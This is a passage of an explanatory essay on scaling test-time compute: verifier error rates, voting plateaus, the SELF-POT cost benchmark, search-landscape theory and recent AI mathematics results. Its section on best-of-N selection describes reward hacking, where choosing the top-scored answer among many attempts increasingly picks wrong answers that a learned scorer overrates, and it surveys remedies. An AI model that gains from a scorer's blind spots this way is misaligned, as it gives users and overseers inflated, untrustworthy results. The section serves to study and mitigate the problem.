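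| Attempts | Coverage | Accuracy, f = 0.05 | Accuracy, f = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 17% | 99% |

At ten attempts the two checkers give similar results, so a small trial could make a checker seem good enough when it will stop all progress a little later.

Odds give another way to see the limit. Before checking, the odds that an attempt is right are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies these odds by 1/f, so f = 0.05 improves them twentyfold and f = 0.0001 ten-thousandfold. The reliability of an accepted answer therefore depends on how small f is compared with p. With f = 0.0001, an accepted answer is 99% likely to be right on a problem with p = 0.01, but only 50% likely on one with p = 0.0001. Larger budgets help mainly by bringing harder problems within range, and those problems need the strictest checkers. Proof checkers,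 whose f is close to zero, remain strict enough as problems get harder, but most checkers don't.

Wrongly rejecting right answers does less harm when the system can easily try again. If the checker accepts only half of the right answers, p becomes p/2 in the formula, and the system needs about twice as many attempts to produce an accepted one. With only one attempt, rejecting a right answer means failing the task. Iyengar describes a software agent that solved 32.5% of tasks unchecked and 25.1% when a model had to approve each solution, because the model rejected correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt.

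### How often real checkers accept wrong answers

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling for code. It used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the checker, and much larger test suites to decide which programs were really correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

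Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to be faulty. In several cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts would still have done worse than GPT-4o with a single attempt. The researchers gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they studied, even if computation was free. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so the programs accepted later came mostly from hard tasks, where faulty programs were more common.

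In Iyengar's figures for one of the same benchmarks, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two findings seem to conflict but can both be true, because a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right and so pass more easily, but there are far fewer of them. If a strong model solved 90% of tasks and a weak one 10%, these acceptance rates would make 97% of the strong model's accepted programs correct, against 88% of the weak model's. Because f depends on the model as well as the checker, developers need to measure it again when they change the model.

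Language models that judge answers can have far higher error rates than test suites. Iyengar found that, across eight judges and a set of mathematics problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Acceptance by such a judge therefore less than doubles the odds that an answer is right.

Asking more judges does little if they make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 51% to 53% and hardly changed accuracy. On difficult science questions, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

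### Why voting stalls

Choosing the most common answer across many attempts doesn't require a checker. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the vote stabilises, and the winner becomes the answer the model is most likely to give. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that accuracy on a whole test must therefore level off at the share of problems for which that answer is right.

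The right answer can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and its other answers are spread over dozens of different mistakes, a vote over many attempts will almost always be right. But if one mistake is more common than the right answer, as in the scheduling puzzle, a vote over many attempts does worse than a single attempt, which is right 30% of the time.

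Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right attempt, reached 88%. Voting, which picks the most common answer, reached 45% after about 64 attempts and then barely moved. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems that voting solved were ones where most attempts were wrong but the wrong answers were scattered.

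Larger models can reach this limit even sooner. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 questions from many academic fields. The model scored 64.3% with one attempt and 68.7% with a vote among ten, after which more attempts stopped helping. Using further model calls to read and combine the earlier answers raised the score to 71.4%, and it was still improving at about 20 times the compute of one attempt. This method can use the reasoning in the attempts, which a vote ignores because it only counts final answers.

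Reasoning models have the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. This did limited harm overall, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed confident, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

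Knowing in advance which problems to vote on would be useful. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tests two signals that take little compute, and finds that neither how far the first few attempts agree nor how uncertain the model is about each token works. If a model tends to give a particular wrong answer, its attempts will agree on that answer.

### Picking the attempt with the highest score

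A learned scorer, usually called a reward model, scores each attempt, and the system submits the one with the highest score. This method can find a right answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts, which a vote would miss. But as with a model judge, a larger pool of attempts gives the scorer more chances to score a wrong answer too highly.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is wrong but has some feature that earns it the highest possible score. The coverage formula applies to these errors as well as to right answers, so the chance of getting at least one is about 1% in ten attempts and 63% in 1,000, and it is almost certain in 10,000. The system gains from better answers when the number of attempts is small, but as the number grows it mostly picks wrong answers that the scorer overrates.

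*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as the number of attempts grew, the learned score kept rising, while true quality rose and then collapsed. Whether such a collapse happens depends on the attempts with the highest scores. Iyengar proves that, as attempts increase, accuracy on a problem approaches the share of these top-scoring attempts that are right, so adding attempts is safe if nearly all of them are right.

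The same scorer can recognise right answers well in one subject and poorly in another. Iyengar examined a score that combines many judges and reward models. On mathematics, choosing the top-scored attempt gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On the science questions, it gave about 43%, worse than asking a single judge.

The proposed remedies all make selection more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers, where the scorer is least reliable. Another approach chooses randomly among the high-scoring answers, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidates, and found a modest improvement. These methods reduce the effect of a bad scorer but add no information about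 which answers are right.

### SELF-POT: charging for selection

Many studies of repeated attempts leave out the cost of choosing between the answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SELF-POT, a benchmark that counts the dollar cost of every model call, including calls that judge or criticise an answer. It has 350 tasks: 60 in competition mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 in using apps, and 30 on the command line. The researchers fixed the list before running any of the methods on it. They tested five cheap reasoning models with up to four times the token allowance of a single answer, and compared them with one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5.

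For programming, each model wrote three programs per task. Yang and colleagues applied different selection rules to the same saved programs, so any difference in results comes only from selection. The "public examples" are the sample inputs and outputs printed with each task. The researchers used a separate set of hidden tests to judge which programs were correct. The totals cover five models with 100 tasks each.

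| Method | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 419 |
| Three attempts, a model judge chooses | 376 |
| Same judge, but take the first non-empty program if it returns nothing usable | 437 |
| Three attempts, choose by public examples | 453 |
| At least one of the three is correct | 457 |

On programming problems, making three attempts and having a judge choose among them scored 8.6 percentage points lower than making one attempt. The extra attempts did produce more correct programs, but the system failed to submit them, so the lower score doesn't show that extra thinking time hurts these models at programming. In 64 of the 81 cases where a correct program was available but not submitted, the system had no valid choice on record, for instance because the judge never named a program in the required format. Submitting the first non-empty program whenever there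 was no valid choice turned the 8.6-point loss into a 3.6-point gain without extra computation.

Using public examples produced 453 successes rather than 376, but the simple fallback would have recovered 61 of the 77 extra successes. Only the other 16 came from better choices between programs. Public examples were still clearly the better method, since they missed only four of the 457 available successes and reduced the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model.

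The mathematics problems had no public examples to test answers against. Yang and colleagues had 292 complete sets of three answers, and 209 of those sets contained a right answer. A judge with the same fallback submitted 186 right answers and voting submitted 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less. Each method missed more than 20 available right answers, while selecting programming answers with public examples missed four.

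On the app tasks, a failed step badly distorted one measurement. The model MiniMax M2.5 completed 12% of the tasks when it started them directly, but 1% or less when it first had to write several plans and choose one. The drop occurred because the planning or choosing step failed on 159 of the 160 tasks, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether comparing plans is useful.

On mathematics, using a better model worked better than extra attempts and cost less. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 46 to 52 out of 60 with three attempts and a judge, at $0.18 per task, while Opus 5.5 got 57 with one attempt, at $0.10. SELF-POT tests only up to four times the normal allowance, so it can't show where any of these curves would level off.

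### When revision helps

A model that revises its answer also has to recognise what is right, because it must decide whether to keep the original. Let p now stand for the share of first answers that are right, r for the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d for the share of right answers that it loses. Revision changes accuracy by

(1 − p)r − pd

Revision raises accuracy when p, the share of answers that are right at first, is below r / (r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and d is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, which puts the threshold at 80%. A model that starts at 60% then improves to 65%, while a model that starts at 90% drops to 87.5%. The second model gets worse because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, and revision is only four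 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong.

The same calculation applies whenever one method overrules another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts "rescues", where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and "regressions", where it replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one. Two methods can have similar net gains but very different numbers of regressions, which matters to a user who was relying on the answers that were already right.

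In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, repeated self-revision scored below a single attempt. Since 64.3% of first answers were right, the share of wrong answers that revision corrected must have been less than 1.8 times the share of right answers it made wrong.

In SELF-POT, revision had almost no effect on mathematics and programming. Two models revised 320 answers between them, with two gains and two losses. One gain came from replacing an answer left empty because the model ran out of tokens. One loss occurred because the critique used up its allowance and the system discarded a correct program. In the other two cases, revision corrected a wrong answer and spoiled a right one.

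## How the shape of a search space sets the returns

More attempts help only if the search can find good solutions among the bad ones. That depends on the search space, which is the set of possible solutions to a problem and how good each one is. Researchers often picture it as a landscape in which each solution is a place and better solutions are higher. Testing a solution measures the height at one place, and thinking helps when those measurements help predict the heights elsewhere.

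### Random, rugged and regular landscapes

*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay on AI and innovation by the economist Tom Cunningham, distinguishes three kinds of landscape. In a random landscape, every option is an independent draw, so testing one reveals nothing about the rest. Discovering new viruses and planets is roughly like this, because theory can't replace looking. A searcher needs only enough intelligence to avoid testing the same option twice.

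In a rugged landscape, only near neighbours are alike. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) uses altitude in the Alps as an example. Moving one metre barely changes the altitude, but the altitude 50 kilometres away is essentially unrelated.

In a regular landscape, distant options share a hidden structure. Cunningham's example is protein folding, where a model trained on known proteins can predict the shape of one that nobody has examined.

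Suppose a problem has 1,000 options in a row, and their quality follows a parabola. A solver who knows this can test three options and calculate which of the 1,000 is best. If quality is random, the solver still knows nothing about the other 997 options after three tests, and more thinking won't change that. If the landscape is rugged, the solver learns something about the options close to the three it tested.

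### How the tail sets the plateau

Random landscapes are the easiest to analyse, because searching one means drawing repeatedly from a probability distribution and keeping the best draw. The table shows the expected best draw for four distributions. The uniform distribution gives any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The normal distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the exponential has mean 1. The Pareto distribution has exponent 2, so the chance of exceeding any value x above 1 is 1/x².

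| Draws | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |

Going from 100 draws to 10,000 improves the Pareto result tenfold and the uniform result by about 1%. The difference comes from the tail, the part of the distribution that contains the rare, very good options. If the distribution is bounded, the best result plateaus just below the limit. With an exponential tail, every tenfold increase in draws adds 2.3 to the best result, so the returns curve is log-linear. The normal distribution has a thinner tail, so each tenfold increase adds a little less than the one before. With a Pareto tail, the returns curve follows a power law.

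How often a search improves on its best result doesn't depend on the tail of the distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that after K draws, the chance of beating the current best on the next draw is about 1 in K for any continuous distribution. In all four columns, the expected number of record-breaking draws is therefore about five in the first 100 and between four and five in the next 9,900. For the same reason, the 400-point Elo gain from ten times as many attempts doesn't depend on the tail.

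Kauffman and Levin reached a similar rule for landscapes that are not random. If each jump is so long that the starting point no longer matters, the search behaves as it would on a random landscape, and the wait for the next improvement roughly doubles after each success. They tested this on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With random rearrangements of a 100-city route, each doubling of the number of rounds brought about 0.8 more improvements, compared with one under their approximation and 0.7 under an exact calculation.

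Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled research as a search for the best draw to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, researchers draw new techniques from distributions that never change, and a technique is worth patenting only if it beats the best one in use. As the best technique improves, beating it takes more draws. Steady percentage growth in productivity therefore requires both steady percentage growth in research effort and a distribution with a Pareto tail. If the tail has exponent 2, research effort that grows by 4% a year yields productivity growth of 2%. With an exponential tail, the same effort would add a constant amount to productivity each year, and the growth rate would drift towards zero.

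Jones found another route to steady growth. If ideas are recipes that either include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, and every new ingredient doubles the number of draws. Productivity can then keep growing exponentially even with a thin tail, provided the number of ingredients also grows exponentially. However, this requires evaluating all the recipes, and 100 ingredients already make about 10^30 of them, so a system that tests recipes one at a time gets no such benefit.

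Cunningham points out that if search were purely random, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer. Most real searches use some knowledge of where to look.

### Searching a rugged landscape

*Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (Callander, 2011) models a rugged landscape as a Brownian path, a line that moves up and down at random from one option to the next. It applies the model to new products. An earlier version, *Searching for Good Policies* (2008), applies it to elections in which voters know the results only of policies that governments have already tried.

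In this model, predictions depend only on the nearest tested options. If option 20 scored 4, option 30 scored 6 and nobody has tried anything between them, the best guess for option 25 is 5, whatever option 10 scored. Uncertainty is greatest halfway between two tested options, and outside the tested range it keeps growing with distance. Since the forecast takes one line of arithmetic, a more intelligent solver can't improve on it and can learn more only by running another test.

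The voters in Callander's model start with large changes in one direction. Once they have good reason to think the best policy lies between two they have tried, they make smaller changes within that gap. Eventually they stop, sometimes with a result far from the one they want, because every untried policy looks too risky. They stop there partly because the model assumes they care only about the next result. A more patient searcher might accept a bad result for the information it provides.

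Giving up early can also be sensible. *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2023) studies a searcher who knows only that similar items have similar quality and wants to avoid missing a good one. For this searcher, the best amount of searching first rises with the complexity of the problem and then falls.

The NK model, developed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, makes ruggedness adjustable. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes a system with N parts, such as the amino acids in a protein. In the simplest version, each part has two settings. Each part's contribution to the overall score depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts. The contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the score is their average. A search changes one part at a time and keeps any change that raises the score. It stops at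 a local peak, where no single change raises the score.

If K is zero, the parts don't affect each other, so there is only one peak and every improvement leads towards it. If K is N − 1, changing one part alters every contribution, so the landscape is completely random. Each solution then has a 1 in N + 1 chance of beating all N of its neighbours, which gives about 2^N/(N + 1) local peaks. With 16 parts there are 65,536 solutions. Simulations averaged 26 peaks at K = 2, 1,109 at K = 8 and 4,370 at K = 15, where the formula gives 3,855.

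In systems with 96 parts, the average climb took 49 steps when no part affected another (K = 0) and five steps when every part affected every other. These climbs ended at peaks that averaged 0.66 and 0.58 respectively, compared with 0.5 for a random solution. A few interactions raised the average peak, to 0.71 at K = 2. In fully connected systems, the peaks that a search can reach fall towards 0.5 as the number of parts grows, which Kauffman and Weinberger call a complexity catastrophe. *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* (Solow, Burnetas and colleagues, 1999) traces it to the model's mathematical assumptions and argues that real evolution need not face this problem.

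An AI that improves one solution step by step plateaus early on a highly connected problem. After a few steps, no small change helps, however much of the budget remains. The system can restart from a different solution, but it is then collecting independent draws again, so its gains depend on the tail of their distribution.

### Whether partial progress is visible

Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex things develop much faster when there are stable stages along the way. Course notes on the paper give the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 10^20 combinations, so a thief who can only test each one by trying the handle needs 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time and needs about 500.

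A thief can open a safe in an afternoon if it clicks at each correct number, but finding the same combination without the clicks is impossible. An AI writing a program gets similar feedback when it sees each of ten separate tests pass. If it sees only a single pass or fail for the whole program, its search is closer to the one without clicks.

### When partial progress misleads

Feedback can also lead a search away from the best answer. Suppose a panel of ten switches scores one point for each switch that is off, but scores 20 when all ten are on. A search that always makes the best single change finds the 20-point setting only if it starts with at least nine switches on, which is true of 11 of the 1,024 settings, or about 1%. Otherwise, it turns switches off until it reaches ten points and stops. Each search takes about 60 tests on average. Testing 60 different settings chosen at random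 would find the 20-point setting about 6% of the time, so following the feedback works worse here than ignoring it.

When the parts of a problem interact only a little, partial progress usually leads toward better solutions. In the NK model with K = 2, where each part's contribution depends on two other parts, the highest peaks lie close together, and uphill searches reach them from the largest areas of the search space. A good solution is therefore a sensible place to start looking for a better one. As K rises, the high peaks quickly scatter.

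Larger steps can help a search escape from a low peak. In simulations by Kauffman and Levin, a search that made one change at a time improved quickly but stalled after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three changes at once kept improving for longer. With four or more, the search slowed down because each step discarded more of what had made the current solution good. A language model can take larger steps deliberately if it detects that a whole approach has failed, but if it only revises its current draft, it will stay on the same peak.

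### Whether the problem splits into parts

Simon illustrated the value of separate units with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished piece on the bench falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies.

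Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a part is added. Tempus then adds all 1,000 parts without interruption only 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten assemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. His estimate leaves out the time Hora spends on uninterrupted assemblies, and including it lowers the ratio to about 2,000.

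An error in a long chain of reasoning can undo all the work done so far. If a proof consists of lemmas that a proof checker can confirm one by one, a mistake means redoing only the current lemma. Splitting a program into separately tested modules limits the damage in the same way.

Splitting a problem also shrinks the search. With 96 two-way choices that don't affect each other, a solver can find the best of about 8 × 10^28 combinations in 97 tests, by testing one starting design and then changing each choice once. This works only if the solver can see the effect of each choice. The ten dials of the working safe are independent too, but this doesn't help the thief, because the door opens only when all ten are right.

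### When testing needs an experiment

A program can be tested in seconds, while a drug takes years to test. Cunningham lists drugs, large AI training runs, and big capital investments as expensive to evaluate. According to Cunningham, Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, who lead AI work at Google, both think AI is useful only where evaluation is cheap. Cunningham disagrees, arguing that AI can also help by predicting which options are worth testing.

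Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works. A laboratory that tests them in random order will need about 500 tests on average to find it. If a model can rank the working compound in the top ten, the laboratory will need at most ten tests. The model's thinking removes nearly all the tests, but each remaining test takes as long as before. In a random landscape, the model could not rank the compounds this way, and the laboratory would still need about 500 tests.

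Some experiments also have to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and usually repeat this several times, so no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. If there are five week-long rounds and each depends on the one before, the work takes five weeks. A larger budget allows more tests within each round but doesn't reduce the number of rounds. A good simulator of the production line might reduce it, because engineers could then run many of the tests in parallel.

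Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, but they are also more alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the table of best draws, 10,000 copies of a model that all favour the same ideas count as far fewer than 10,000 independent draws.

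### A landscape depends on the solver

The shape of a search space depends on which options we treat as neighbours, as Kauffman and Levin point out using the travelling salesman problem. If a step means swapping two cities, a 100-city route has 4,950 neighbours. Changing the step to an exchange of four cities keeps the same possible routes and lengths but gives each route different neighbours, so local peaks appear in different places.

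When a language model does the searching, which solutions are neighbours depends on the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, had models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o era write algorithms, test them and revise the best, with up to 2,000 evaluations per run. They treated two algorithms as neighbours if a model had produced one from the other. In the resulting networks for the same task, designing a method for the travelling salesman problem, one model's algorithms formed clusters about 13 times as often as another's.

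The results also depended on the task. In most of the routing and packing tasks, about 80% of the algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range. When the task was to find a formula for bacterial growth, 98% were far from the best, probably because a small change to a formula can alter its results completely. These maps cover only the parts of the search space that a model explored, so they can't fully separate the effect of the problem's shape from the effect of how the model searched.

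Knowledge changes the shape of a search space in a similar way. The digits 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, 3 look random, but someone who recognises them as part of pi knows that the next digit is 2. A search space can therefore be random for one model and regular for a better one. The weaker model gains from searching only through lucky guesses, while the stronger one may hardly need to search.

### What would make the theory predictive

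This lets the theory explain almost any result after the fact, by calling the landscape regular if extra thinking helped and random if it didn't. Cunningham's draft shows how loose the categories are. In the newer introduction, Cunningham treats plant breeding by simple selection as a random landscape where AI will help little. In the older one, further down the page, Cunningham lists agriculture as rugged and expects rapid discoveries in rugged fields if AI can reveal the landscape.

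Research on antibodies ran into a similar problem. As the immune system adapts to an infection, its antibodies improve through about six to eight mutations. In 1987 Kauffman and Levin showed that a completely random landscape fits this figure reasonably well, since it predicts at most about ten steps. Two years later Kauffman and Weinberger fitted the same figure with K set to about 40, which makes the landscape rugged but not random. The length of the climb was therefore not enough to distinguish the two landscapes. But once Kauffman and Weinberger had fixed K, they could make other predictions that experiments can test, such as that only 1% to 2% of the variants of an early antibody would be improvements.

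The same approach could work for AI. Researchers would first fix the model and the way it represents solutions, then have it test a few hundred options and predict the quality of others before testing them. The landscape would be rugged for that model if it could predict only close relatives of the tested options, and regular if it could also predict distant ones. The researchers would then have to forecast the returns curve before running the model with larger budgets. Trammell proposes a related experiment on parallel work, in which AI agents in teams of increasing size would have a fixed period to try to speed up the training of a small language model. This would show how large a team can get before extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

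The sizes of improvements are evidence about the tail. Kortum's Pareto tail implies a constant flow of large advances, while Jones's thin tail implies a growing flow of small ones. Kortum saw support for the Pareto tail in the flat number of US patents granted to US inventors. Jones cites later growth in patents and academic publications as support for the thin tail.

Forecasting a plateau from small budgets is harder, because the search may not have found the best options yet. Suppose quality follows the exponential distribution in the table but can never exceed 10. Up to 1,000 draws, the cap lowers the expected best by less than 0.05, so a researcher would still see a log-linear curve. By 100,000 draws, the uncapped search would average 12.1, while the capped one would have leveled off at 10.

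## Mathematics and code: problems with cheap, reliable checks

The largest thinking budgets so far have gone to mathematics and programming. In mathematics, the answer follows from definitions and known theorems, so a model never has to wait for outside information. A person or a program can check each step of an argument, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. Programming works the same way when the specification is complete, because the model can run its code, see the output within seconds and try again.

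After o1 came out in 2024, ARC Prize extended this reasoning, arguing that accuracy will keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as the search has an external checker that recognises the answer. The only conceptual limit would then be decidability, meaning whether some procedure can settle the problem. The practical limit is much lower, because even a perfect checker can't raise coverage.

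### From many attempts to one trusted proof

A proof assistant such as Lean verifies each step of a proof as a model writes it. If Lean rejects a step, the model reads the error message and tries again. A model that gets 95% of steps right will almost never write a 100-step proof without a mistake. If Lean catches each mistake as it happens, and every new try has the same 95% chance, the model finishes after about 105 tries in total.

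Lean also lets thousands of agents work on the same proof. Nobody has to trust the agent that proved a lemma, because Lean can recheck the lemma and everything that depends on it. Readers can ignore the failed attempts and most of the proof, but they still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because if the formal statement leaves out a condition, Lean will certify a proof of a different theorem.

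### The unit-distance conjecture

Suppose you want to place nine dots on paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. A straight line gives eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better for large numbers of dots, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, he conjectured that n points never have more than n^(1 + o(1)) such pairs, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

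In May, OpenAI (2026) published a disproof by an unreleased general-purpose model that the company had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, drawing dots and counting pairs would not have revealed the improvement, and the model had to search among arguments instead.

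According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the OpenAI team simply asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. The model built a highly symmetrical grid in a higher dimension, using number systems that extend the ordinary integers, and projected the grid onto the plane. Live in the Future reports Sawin's account of the decisive step, which was to keep the scale fixed and move to a richer number system each time, rather than take larger pieces of a single extended number system, which only gives Erdős's old bound again.

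Most experts had believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, listed all the conditions a person would have had to meet to succeed, including spending serious time on the problem, betting against Erdős, and thinking of extending the original construction to general number systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another mathematician, told Scientific American that AIs can pursue difficult routes for longer without getting overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the experts who later studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. On this evidence, the model's advantage was that it persisted with known tools on a route people had considered unpromising.

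Checking the result took far less work than finding it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a version of the proof that people verified without a proof assistant. The proof and its overview take up about four pages.

OpenAI afterwards measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of thinking time. It published the results as a chart, and the text of the announcement gives no numbers. The chart covers a single problem, which OpenAI picked because a model had already solved it, so it can't show whether more thinking time would help with problems that remain open.

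The cost is also uncertain. AI Productivity's *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000* repeats the cost figure from a newsletter. Hundreds of pages of reasoning might come to a few hundred thousand tokens, or around $10 at Fable 5.2's price, so $1,000 would pay for dozens of attempts.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes effort used a much larger budget. It began on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier problems. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that the speed of such a fluid can become infinite, even with no outside force.

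OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can also reach infinite speed if a smooth outside force acts on it. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Scientific American wrote that this certification all but guarantees the proof is correct.

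The 130 billion output tokens spent on Navier–Stokes averaged about 13 million per agent. A single agent writing at the same average speed would have needed about a century, so getting an answer within days required dividing the work, but nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have been enough. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. The result shows that an enormous token budget can succeed on a problem of this kind, but not how much a smaller or larger budget would have achieved.

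Outside information may have helped too. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumours were about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been studying the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI had heard of this approach and adopted it, and that almost nobody else was using it. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. If a hint about the right approach did reach the agents, it could have saved them a great deal of searching, and the same budget might achieve less on a problem without one.

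Live Science also reports OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost exactly that at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That total covers all the problems OpenAI tried, so the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million. The announcement reports no solutions to the other Millennium problems, but OpenAI had cut those efforts short, so the lack of solutions is not evidence of a plateau.

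### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

In October 2026 OpenAI tried breadth instead, giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable code. Retraction Watch reported that, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Lean catches such errors as long as the formal statement is correct.

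The returns to more thinking time depend on whether the model has any chance of solving the other 3,600 or so problems. If it had the same 9.3% chance of success on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve about 62% of them. If it always solved the same 9.3% of problems and never the rest, even ten thousand attempts at each would still solve only 9.3%. Both assumptions predict the same result from a single attempt.

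OpenAI could tell these cases apart with little compute by rerunning the model on the 372 problems it had solved. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve only about 35 of them again. If it solved nearly all of them again, the problems would be sharply divided into easy ones and ones the model rarely or never solves. The actual distribution is probably between these extremes, since Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites a steady rise in benchmark coverage, which a mix of easy and hard problems produces.

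The single prompt limits the number of separate attempts, but the model can still work for a long time on one prompt. A failure after millions of tokens is stronger evidence that more thinking would not help than a failure after a few thousand. Some problems may need theory that nobody has developed yet, and the model might have solved others with a little more thinking.

Success rates from different releases are hard to compare for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results in August. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. Even if the rumour is true, the rise from 2% to 9% could reflect a better model, easier problems or a looser standard for what counts as progress.

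Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come on problems posed by Erdős, and that mathematicians are asking what makes these problems unusual before drawing conclusions about the rest of the field.

### Finding an idea and carrying it out

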